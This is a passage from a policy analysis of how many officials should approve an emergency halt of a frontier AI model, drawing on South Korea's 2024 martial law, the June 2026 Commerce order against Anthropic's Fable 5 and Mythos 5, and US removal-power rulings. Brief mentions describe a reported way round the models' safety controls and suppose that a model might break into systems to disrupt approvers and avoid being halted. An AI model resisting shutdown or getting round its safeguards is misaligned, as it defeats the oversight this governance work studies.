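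The agencies missed the deadline for the bonus rule, and nothing happened. If the three institutions had still been arguing on Wednesday morning, Banco Popular would have been unable to open, and everyone would have known whom to blame. Missing a deadline to approve an AI halt would be more like missing the bonus rule deadline, because Halden's model would keep running. A deadline for approval may have little effect unless the law says what happens when an approver does not answer.

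| Form | Who must agree | Observed time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote: Financial Stability Oversight Council | Two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary | 105 days from formal notice for MetLife, after a long review | Members can outvote the one who knows the subject best |
| Chain: grid security emergency | The President, then the Energy Secretary | None, since no president appears to have used it | Nobody checks the same question twice |
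| Alternative starters: emergency medical products | One of three secretaries, then the Health Secretary | Same day in February 2020; about a month in 2018 | The Health Secretary can ignore another department's finding |
| Different thresholds: Entity List | A majority to add a name; all members to remove one | Vote due within 30 days; actual times not public | One agency can prolong a restriction that the others would lift |
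| Successive approvals: Banco Popular | ECB, Single Resolution Board and European Commission | Within a day; under 90 minutes for the last approval | Investors could not tell which institution to sue |

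## Do extra approvals stop officials from abusing an emergency power?

Most officials in the financial emergencies seem to have been trying to solve a real problem. Required approvers are also meant to guard against officials who misuse a power, such as a Commerce Secretary who wants to shut down Halden because its chief executive has criticised the President.

### Refusal, deterrence and the record

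Suppose this Secretary has only the disputed logs, and the law requires the Director of National Intelligence to concur. The extra approval can protect Halden in three ways. The Director might read the logs and refuse. The Secretary might expect a refusal and never ask. Or the Director might agree, but only after the Secretary had sent written reasons to another agency, where investigators could later find them.

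Formal refusals are easy to observe, as when the energy commission voted against the coal and nuclear payments that the Energy Secretary proposed in 2017. But the number of refusals does not show how many requests were improper, because it also includes any warranted halts that approvers blocked. A low number is ambiguous too. Judges refuse few warrant applications, which could mean that they approve almost anything or that officials bring them only strong applications.

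Deterrence is harder to study because a deterred order is never issued. Good evidence would be a draft order that the Secretary dropped after learning that the Director would object, or a fall in the number of orders after Congress added an approver. Researchers would have to rule out other reasons for the fall, such as fewer dangerous models. They can also compare countries whose laws require different numbers of approvals.

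Evidence that the record matters would be a case in which a court, legislature or journalist exposed an abuse using a document that officials had written for an approver. A record may discourage the next official if the first one suffers for the abuse, but it doesn't prevent the abuse it documents. Officials who fear exposure may also write as little as possible, or write something false.

### South Korea's martial law, December 2024

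President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:29 p.m. on December 3, 2024, according to Kwak's *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (2025). The country was not at war. Yoon had long been in conflict with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, and he later said he had meant the declaration as a warning about the opposition's conduct.

Under South Korean law, the Cabinet had to deliberate on such a declaration, and the Prime Minister and the relevant ministers had to countersign it, according to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. Deliberation is a form of consultation, while countersignature is closer to concurrence, since a minister can decline to sign.

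Yoon called about half the Cabinet to his office. Nine other members heard about the meeting too late or not at all. The meeting lasted only minutes, and he went on live television as soon as enough ministers had arrived for a quorum. Several people who attended testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

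The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. Its verdict, which *SPECIAL NOTE* reproduces in The Korea Herald's translation, found that no real deliberation had taken place, because Yoon had briefly explained his purpose but had not described the details or let ministers state their opinions. He had also gone ahead without the countersignatures. South Korea had a rule resembling concurrence, but it failed because Yoon ignored it and the army and police acted on his declaration.

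The National Assembly stopped Yoon by using its constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. He tried to prevent the vote. The court found that he told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he phoned the head of the national police six times. The police chief ordered a blockade of the building, and some lawmakers climbed a wall to get in. Within hours they had voted to end martial law, and the Cabinet lifted it.

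The court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Kwak also credits members of both political camps, who voted together. It must have helped that lawmakers, unlike the ministers Yoon had appointed and could dismiss, did not owe him their jobs.

#### What the cabinet rule did afterwards

The rule on deliberation restrained Yoon very little that night, but prosecutors later used it against him. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to five years in prison on charges that included violating ministers' right to deliberate. Judge Baek Dae-hyun said the constitution required deliberation to prevent abuse and stop a president from deciding alone, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-president sentenced to 5 years in prison in first martial law-linked ruling* (2026).

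The January court partly acquitted Yoon because two of the absent ministers had been on his invitation list. In April the Seoul High Court reversed that acquittal and raised the sentence to seven years (ABC News, *S. Korean court sentences ex-Pres. to 7 years*). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July. A rule about whom to invite is easier to apply than a rule against bad motives, because prosecutors can count the people left out.

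The same judgments held Yoon guilty of falsifying the official proclamation to hide the lapse, and of later destroying it. He evidently feared that somebody might check whether he had followed the procedure, so he forged a record that became evidence against him. But the prospect of punishment had not deterred him, and the final judgment came 19 months after the declaration. He is also appealing a life sentence for leading an insurrection, and News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027.

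Prosecutors also charged the Prime Minister, Han Duck-soo, with proposing the Cabinet meeting to make the declaration look legitimate. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court reduced the sentence to 15. In November 2026 the Supreme Court voted 9–3 to send the case back, finding that prosecutors had not proved he intended to help Yoon, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Han had testified that he tried to talk Yoon out of the declaration.

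Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the majority called the meeting little more than a formality that could not have constrained Yoon. The three dissenters thought Han had foreseen that the meeting would serve as a pretext and had worked only on getting a quorum. Whatever Han intended, they have a point about the risk, because an approval too weak to stop an order can still make it look lawful. If the Director of National Intelligence approved the Halden order after a two-minute phone call, the public might, without good reason, trust it more than an order from the Secretary alone.

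Han's trial also shows that an official who goes along with an abuse may go to prison. That risk could make required approvers more careful, but it could also deter them from signing a warranted halt, especially if the evidence is uncertain.

#### How an AI halt would differ

A concurrence rule is easier to enforce against a Commerce Secretary than it was against Yoon. Soldiers who receive an order at night are unlikely to ask whether the right ministers have countersigned it, while Halden's lawyers would ask at once. If the law says that a halt order has no legal effect without two signatures, they can check for both in a minute and advise the company to keep the model running if one is missing. But a company that needs government contracts or licences might still obey a defective order to avoid a fight.

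Abuse of an AI halt would also be harder to detect than abuse of martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court could see that the country was not in a military emergency. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong quotes the court's view that a president may not declare martial law "merely in anticipation of a possible crisis". Officials would have to order an AI halt in anticipation, before the model had hurt anyone. A judge who looked at Halden a year after a halt and found no disaster could not tell whether the halt had prevented one or had never been needed. The judge would depend much more on what officials had written down before they acted.

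### What cross-country research has found

Martial law in South Korea is a single, extreme case. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency rules across many countries. In *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (2015), they report that nine out of ten countries had such rules in their constitutions by 2015.

To compare countries' constitutional emergency rules, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, built an Indicator of Emergency Powers from six elements, including who may declare an emergency and who must approve it. They also sorted the constitutions into six groups with similar combinations of rules. The indicator combines the approval rule with other features, such as the extra powers a government gains, so two countries can have the same score even though only one requires a second approval.

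Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, studied how often governments declared states of emergency between 1985 and 2014. At least 137 countries had at least one emergency in that period. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This suggests that written rules restrain governments, but it is only indirect evidence about requiring a second approver, because it compares having rules with having none. The comparison also doesn't adjust for other ways the two groups may differ, such as wealth or stability.

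Other results in that paper are mixed. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that even governments that had taken power in a military coup seemed to observe some constitutional limits, which is encouraging because such governments had already shown that they would break the law. But a large natural disaster was more likely to lead to a declared emergency in countries where the legislature had more power, so giving another body a role does not always mean fewer emergencies. Leaders may be more willing to declare an emergency when others share the responsibility.

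The best support for extra approvals comes from Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, a study of how governments behave after natural disasters. Basic human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to call. They thought the most plausible explanation for another of their results was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, a constitution can make an emergency easy to call by requiring few people to agree or by accepting many grounds for one.

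#### More approvals, more unlawful emergencies

A later study seems to show the opposite. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

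Requiring a second chamber's approval could raise the share of emergencies that are unlawful even if it prevented abuse, because each extra requirement is another rule a government can break. Suppose a president who can declare emergencies alone does so ten times, each time lawfully. The country then requires the second chamber's approval, and the president declares only six emergencies, two of them without that approval. The share of unlawful emergencies has risen from zero to a third, although there were four fewer emergencies.

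The result could also mean that leaders who expect a refusal often go ahead anyway, as Yoon did. In that case, requiring the second chamber's approval would not stop them, but it would still help courts identify the violation. The correlation does not show which explanation is right. A declaration can also be unlawful without being abusive, for example if a government misses a procedural step during a real flood, and a government could follow every step and still use the power to silence its critics.

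It is hard to tell from any of these comparisons whether extra approvals affect abuse. A country with a history of abused emergencies may add approvals because of it, so the approvals would appear alongside abuse without having caused it. The counts also cover only declared emergencies, so they would miss a government that avoided a strict procedure by using an ordinary law. This is a serious gap for AI, because the US government used an ordinary export law in June 2026.

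### The order against Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the public three days earlier. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026). By 12:25 a.m. on Saturday, Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported that both models were offline.

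Most of what outsiders know about the letter comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to criticise it. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern in detail. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals away from frontier models.

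If Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act, as seems most likely, it probably didn't need any other department's agreement to send the letter. Lutnick may have asked for other officials' views or followed the President's wishes. No public document settles this.

#### Two accounts of the reasons

The government believed that someone had found a way round the models' safety controls. Anthropic says officials described the method only verbally, as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. David Sacks's fuller account, which included a claim about a cyber weapon, made the flaw sound much more serious. It is unclear even which model had the flaw, since Aydoğan Ağlarcı names Fable 5 and La Nouvelle Tribune names Mythos 5.

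Anthropic replied that the order resulted from a misunderstanding. It said it had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. Before the release, it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and nobody had found a universal way around them. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model.

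Critics suspected a worse motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, after negotiations with the company failed. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. It had also filed confidentially earlier that month to sell shares to the public, with a valuation of $965 billion, so it had a strong reason to end the conflict quickly.

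Some facts fit a genuine security concern better than revenge. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. But a short, narrow order could also serve as a warning to a company that had defied the Pentagon. The motive remains uncertain, and both explanations could be partly true.

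#### Would a required approver have changed anything?

How much an extra approval protects against abuse depends heavily on who gives it. The Defense Secretary would almost certainly have agreed, since his department was in a lawsuit with Anthropic and he publicly celebrated the order. His approval would have added little protection, and it would have made the order look better supported than it was.

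The government's own testers would have been more useful. They had worked on the safeguards before the release, so they could have compared the reported flaw with what they already knew and tried the same request on GPT-5.5. If other models had done equally well, the case for restricting only Anthropic's would have been much weaker. But the testers would have had their own bias against the order, because agreeing to it might have meant admitting they had missed something. If they worked under Lutnick, they might also have hesitated to refuse.

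A federal judge would probably have asked for more than a verbal description. The judge might then have refused the order, or Commerce might have prepared a better case over the weekend. Customers would have kept two useful models if Anthropic was right about the flaw, but if Sacks was right, anyone who knew the method would have had a few more days to use it. The judge could also have asked whether Anthropic could sort its users by nationality, and would have learned that the order would cut off Americans too.

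Deterrence is harder to assess because the public record does not show which other measures Commerce considered. If someone else had needed to read the evidence, Commerce might never have asked for the order, or it might have sent Anthropic a deadline for fixing the flaw instead.

The most likely effect of requiring an approver, even a friendly one, would have been a better record of why Lutnick acted. He would have had to give another official some reason. If the law had required that reason in writing, it would have been on paper before the public argument began, and Congress could have compared it with what Sacks said later. Much of it might have been secret, and a determined Secretary could have written something vague. Still, investigators would have had a document from June 12, and they could have asked the approver why they found it convincing.

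Anthropic objected mainly to how the government had acted. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Requiring a second approver does not guarantee such a process. If both officials had relied on the same verbal account, the evidence for the order would have been no better.

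#### Pressure outside the approval rule

An approval rule for halt orders would also not have covered some of the government's actions that month. On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for certain "trusted" US organisations while everyone else waited. Officials who can choose which customers get a product back can reward friends and punish critics, even if the original halt was justified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". To guard against this, Congress would have to require several officials to agree to exceptions as well as to the halt itself.

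OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access to a small group of vetted partners instead, CNA reports. A concurrence rule for halt orders would not have applied, because the request was not binding. But OpenAI might not have felt free to refuse, having just watched Anthropic lose two models in an evening. Such requests become more tempting as Congress makes formal halts harder to issue, and they may leave no record. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a frontier model in writing and report it to the committees that would receive a halt order. This would create a record while still letting officials ask for a delay quickly.

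## Who should the required approvers be, and what if one is missing?

Suppose Congress required the Commerce Secretary to get the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence before halting Halden's model. The President can dismiss either official. If the President wanted the halt and the Director refused, the President could replace the Director with someone more willing. This requirement would protect Halden fairly well against a Commerce Secretary who had made a mistake or held a grudge, but much less against a President who wanted the company closed.

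Officials whom a president can dismiss sometimes refuse to do what the president wants. In October 1973 President Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they caused an outcry that led the House to start an impeachment inquiry. The prospect of such an outcry might deter a president from forcing through a poorly justified halt order, but a president willing to face it could still have Halden taken offline the same day.

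### What the Supreme Court left of independence

Congress used to be able to give officials more protection by assigning a power to a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The case arose after Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but said that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

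The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. The Supreme Court's example was the FTC's ability to make a company obey an order, under threat of penalties, before the case reaches a court. A halt order would work the same way, so the President could almost certainly dismiss the members of a commission that issued halt orders. Members of a commission that could only block halt orders would have a slightly better argument for protection from dismissal, because they would never enforce anything.

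The opinion also contains an argument against shared decisions. In the 1780s most state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the Framers chose a single President partly because they had seen how badly that worked. The justices quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A President could cite this passage against a law that made the White House wait for an agency's agreement. The passage would count less against a law that made one cabinet secretary wait for another, since the President remains in charge of both. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. Requiring two officials to agree is therefore probably lawful if the President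 can dismiss both, but partly because it restrains the President so little.

#### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud before she took office. The justices voted 5–4 to let her stay while she challenged the dismissal. They upheld the law that protects governors from dismissal without cause, and held that before dismissing a governor, the President must tell her the evidence and give her a chance to respond. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet that standard.

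The justices did not decide whether Trump could dismiss Cook after a proper hearing, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still dismiss Fed governors if they establish cause more carefully. Even so, of all the executive branch officials who might approve a halt, the governors now have the most secure jobs.

For that reason, Congress could not safely make the Federal Reserve Board an approver of AI halts. The Supreme Court majority upheld the governors' protection because the founding generation had also created the first national banks free of presidential control. In a footnote, the Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and shutting down Halden has nothing to do with monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) adds that it is still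 unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep their protection.

A new agency would have even less to rely on. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that courts might look for founding-era models before accepting another. An AI safety commission probably has no such model.

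#### Commissions and the FDIC

Lawyers differ on how much *Slaughter* has already settled for other commissions. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats for-cause protection as gone for agencies such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, since the case concerned only the FTC, but it expects that the President can now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. FERC unanimously rejected the Energy Secretary's proposal to pay coal and nuclear plants extra when its members still had statutory protection from dismissal. Commissioners who voted the same way today would probably be risking their jobs.

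The FDIC was never as independent as its reputation suggested. K&L Gates' *Independent Agencies Quick Guide* (November 2025) described protection from dismissal as "not explicit" in the statute that sets up the FDIC board. Two of the five directors hold their seats because they run other agencies, and the President could dismiss both even before the Supreme Court's ruling. Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, counted the FDIC among the agencies the ruling directly affects.

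This weakens the three-key determination as a model. The President can dismiss the Treasury Secretary and, most likely, the FDIC directors, so only the Federal Reserve Board is well placed to resist the White House. If an AI law copied the rule with three ordinary agencies, none of them would be well placed to do so.

#### Dismissing the members who object

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a commission to act by supermajority. Since most commissions have a bare majority from the President's party, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. If members are dismissed, whether that agreement is still needed depends on how the law counts votes.

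Under a rule like the one in banking, a five-member AI commission would need two-thirds of its serving members to approve a halt. With all seats filled, four must agree, so two members can block the Halden order. If the President dismisses those two, only two of the remaining three need to agree. If the law instead requires four votes regardless of how many members are serving, dismissing the two objectors leaves the commission unable to approve anything. The fixed number protects Halden better, but two ordinary vacancies would also prevent the commission from approving a halt that everyone thought necessary.

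### Comparing the candidates

The table gives rough judgments of five possible approvers. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government.

| Approver | Can the President dismiss them? | Technical knowledge | Access to secret information | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cabinet secretary | Yes | Depends on the department | Full | Hours |
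| CAISI or a similar body | Yes, at least through the Commerce Secretary | High | Partial | Hours for a model it has tested, longer for a new one |
| Multi-member commission | Probably | High if it hires well | Possible with clearances | Hours to days |
| Federal judge | No | Low | Possible under special procedures | Hours to days |
| Outside evaluator | No, but officials can revoke its licence | High | Usually little | Hours for a model it already assesses |

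**Cabinet secretaries** are the easiest to add because they already have staff, secure telephones and access to intelligence. The Energy Secretary, for example, oversees national laboratories that could judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons was dangerous. But a secretary whose department was in a dispute with the AI company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, would be a poor choice.

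**CAISI**, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would probably understand Halden's logs better than any secretary. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary would need a subordinate's consent. That could be awkward and could also raise a constitutional problem. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make final decisions that no superior could review. A CAISI director with a binding veto might need to be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. So might the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.

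Congress could give the technical body a smaller role instead. If the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment using those methods before a final order. The assessment goes to Congress with the order. If CAISI had to write and sign the assessment instead, the Secretary could still overrule its conclusions, but four congressional committees would see the disagreement. A provisional order needs no assessment, so this change wouldn't help Halden in the first few weeks.

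**A commission** could recruit specialists, and members from the other party would read the evidence and could object in public. That has some value even if the President can dismiss them, because a dissent written before the dismissal stays on the record. Much of the delay commissions are known for comes from hearings and notice periods that Congress can waive in an emergency, and members can vote in writing without meeting.

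**Outside evaluators** may know a model better than anyone else outside the company. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require them to demonstrate independence from the AI industry and report their funding sources, and GAO would report every year on whether they were independent in practice. They would still depend on the developer for fees and on the Under Secretary for a licence. The bill would also protect a licensed evaluator from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection may be reasonable for a firm that only gives an opinion, but a firm that could block a halt would have the government's power with almost none of the liability. Evaluators seem better suited to raising the alarm, as the bill has them do, than to approving the order.

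#### The case for a judge

A federal judge is the only candidate who is clearly outside the President's control. Judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. They are also used to urgent requests. They approve search warrants by telephone at night, and under the rules of civil procedure they can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The federal trial court in Washington has more than a dozen judges, so a halt would not have to wait for any particular one.

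Secrecy need not rule out judges either. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal trial judges, has reviewed secret surveillance requests since the late 1970s. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside advisers, including experts in communications technology. A court handling AI halts could keep a similar list of cleared specialists to help judges who lack technical knowledge.

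The main argument against requiring a judge's approval is that few judges know anything about frontier models. A judge who did not understand the logs might defer to the government, as courts often do on national security, and the approval would then add delay without much protection. Or the judge might wait for better evidence while the model kept running. An adviser can explain what a log file is, but may not be able to settle a disagreement between Halden's engineers and the government's within a day.

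American courts also rely on each side to expose the weaknesses in the other's case. This takes time because Halden would need to read the evidence, find its own experts and reply, and the loser could ask an appeals court to step in. The government could apply without telling Halden, as it does for surveillance, but the court would then be more likely to miss errors. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Surveillance court judges had approved all four applications without hearing from anyone who had a reason to challenge the FBI's claims.

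A judge also cannot order a halt that the government never requests. The Supreme Court described deciding whether to go to court as a core executive power, so Congress probably could not let an independent body file for a halt over the President's objection. The court step in Anthropic's draft bill would therefore guard only against wrongful halts.

Congress might try to combine independence with expertise by creating a specialised AI court whose judges served fixed terms. *Slaughter* left open whether judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from dismissal. The idea is worth exploring, but a halt law that depended on such a court might spend its first years in litigation.

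### Why Congress cannot hold the veto itself

The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* rules out using a congressional committee as an approver, which might otherwise look like a good choice because members of Congress do not owe their jobs to the President. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had decided to let him stay. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's by passing a resolution that needed no approval from the Senate or the President.

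The justices held that Congress is making law when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, so both houses must pass the measure and send it to the President, who can veto it. A halt law therefore could not require a Senate committee's consent or let the House cancel an order by its own vote. Congress also could not give either power to the head of GAO, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars it from giving executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law by a vote, but a US statute could not give Congress an equivalent power.

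Congress can still pass a joint resolution ending a halt, and can set up in advance a procedure that guarantees a quick vote. But the President can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. A company that wanted Congress to end a halt the President supported would face the same obstacle.

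Congressional committees also have informal influence. Since 1983 Congress has passed hundreds of provisions that require agencies to get a committee's approval. These provisions are not enforceable, but agencies often comply because the same committees oversee their budgets. For the same reason, a Commerce Secretary might call a committee's leaders before halting Halden, but could go ahead even if they objected.

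### When an approver cannot be reached

On September 11, 2001, only one member of the Federal Reserve Board was in Washington. The following year Congress passed a rule, now 12 U.S.C. 248(r), for emergency lending votes when governors are missing. Such a vote normally needs five governors. If fewer than five are in office, all of them must agree. If governors are in office but out of reach, as few as two can act, provided that every available governor agrees.

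The available governors must also find that action is necessary to prevent or reduce serious harm to the economy or the financial system, that they have tried every means of reaching the others, and that the decision cannot wait until enough of them can be contacted. They must put these findings in writing and send the record to the absent governors and to Congress. The Federal Reserve must be able to demand immediate repayment of any loan it makes this way.

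The Board used the rule on March 14, 2008, for the bridge loan in the Bear Stearns rescue. The Board had two empty seats, and one of its five members, Frederic Mishkin, was travelling and could not be reached. The rule let the other four approve the loan without him.

The drafting would suit a halt law because it lets officials act without a colleague they cannot reach, but not over a colleague's objection. If colleagues had reached Mishkin and he had said no, they could not have approved the loan. A chairman would also find it hard to exploit the rule by calling a vote while a critic was on a plane, since the others would have to record their attempts to reach the critic and explain why they could not wait. President Yoon, by contrast, needed only a quorum of ministers and left out much of his Cabinet.

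The rule covers only the governors. When Congress made the Treasury Secretary a required approver in 2010, it did not add a similar rule for when the Secretary cannot be reached. Anyone adding an approver to the FRONTIER Act could easily make the same omission.

### When the seat is empty

A vacancy can last for years, while an absent official may be back within hours. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has five seats and needs a quorum of three members to make valid decisions. Two seats were already empty when Norman Bay resigned in early February 2017, leaving only two members. Just before losing their quorum, the commissioners approved several gas pipelines and authorised staff to handle some routine business. Staff could not decide contested pipeline applications, so those waited until new commissioners arrived in August. A halt order against an unwilling company would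 be at least as contested, so a similar delegation to staff might not cover it.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, fared much worse. It has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. From January 2017 it had one, Mark Robbins, who kept reading cases and recording votes that had no legal effect without a second member's. He left in early 2019, and the board then had no members until March 2022. By then almost 3,800 cases were waiting.

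Acting without a quorum is risky. The National Labor Relations Board operated with two members for 27 months from the start of 2008 and decided nearly 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the Board had needed three members to decide them. If a two-member AI commission approved the Halden order, Halden's lawyers could get it thrown out without arguing about the model.

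A President can now create this situation deliberately. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left the same labour board with two members again. If an AI commission had to approve every halt, a President who opposed all halts could block them by dismissing enough members. The Senate could do something similar by refusing to confirm new ones, a point the Congressional Research Service makes about quorum rules in general. One house of Congress would then have a kind of veto after all, but only over all halts at once.

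### Deputies, spare approvers and deadlines

When the missing approver is a single official, the simplest remedy is to let a deputy act. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, when a Senate-confirmed official dies, resigns or cannot do the job, the first deputy generally takes over unless the President picks someone else from a limited group. The Act does not cover members of most independent commissions, which is why nobody could fill in at FERC or the Merit Systems Protection Board. It is also unclear whether the Act applies when the Director of National Intelligence is only briefly unreachable, such as when asleep or on a plane.

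A halt law could name two or three deputies in order and let the next one decide if the Director did not answer. Choosing them in advance would make it harder for the President to pick a compliant substitute during an emergency. The law should also forbid one person from giving two of the required approvals, because one official can hold two posts. In 2025, Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

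A k-of-n rule deals with absence without anyone having to prove it. If any two of three named officials are enough, the Halden order can go ahead while the third is out of reach, but also when the third has read the logs and objects. If the only reason for a 2-of-3 rule is that officials travel, deputies or a version of the Federal Reserve's rule would work better, because an official who objects could still block the order.

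Another remedy is to give each approver a fixed number of hours to respond. If the approver doesn't, the law can treat silence as agreement, as the receivership rules do when a court does not rule within 24 hours, or pass the decision to someone else, such as a deputy. Treating silence as agreement prevents a slow approver from blocking a necessary halt. But it also lets a nervous Director avoid responsibility by not answering, and gives a Commerce Secretary with a weak case a reason to send the file in the middle of the night, when it is less likely to be reviewed in time. Passing the decision to a deputy avoids most of this, because someone still has to read the logs and approve the halt. Under either rule, the time limit should start when the approver's office confirms that it has the complete file.

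Vacancies need a separate provision. If an approver's post has been empty for, say, 30 days, the law could transfer the approval role to another named official until someone fills the post. Otherwise a President or the Senate could disable the halt power by leaving one post vacant.

### Attacks on the approvers' communications

Each required approver is one more person an attacker could cut off. If the order needs three signatures, someone who wants Halden's model to keep running only has to delay one of them, perhaps by disabling a telephone or getting into an email account. The attacker could be a foreign government that wanted the weights, or conceivably the model itself, if it had reached the outside server and could break into other systems.

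An attacker could also mislead an approver. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI-generated voice and text messages to impersonate Secretary of State Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable. A similar impersonator could tell the Director of National Intelligence that Commerce had withdrawn its request. Adding approvers makes it harder to cause a wrongful halt by deception, because the attacker would have to fool all of them, but an attacker trying to prevent a warranted halt would need to fool only one.

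Deputies and k-of-n rules reduce this risk, especially if the officials work in different places and use different networks. Officials could also agree in advance on codes for confirming each other's identity, as the military does for nuclear orders, and practise using them. They should also check what software they use to read the evidence. If the Director's staff summarise the logs with Halden's own model, the Director is relying partly on that model to judge it.

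## How do extra approvers change the odds of a wrongful or a missed halt?

Each official who must approve a halt can catch a mistake in the request, but can also block a necessary halt. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same problem for investment projects. They compared two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, several firms judge projects separately, and a project goes ahead if any of them accepts it. They showed that if the people judging are equally able, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and also more of the bad ones. The more good proposals there are, the better the polyarchy does relative to the hierarchy.

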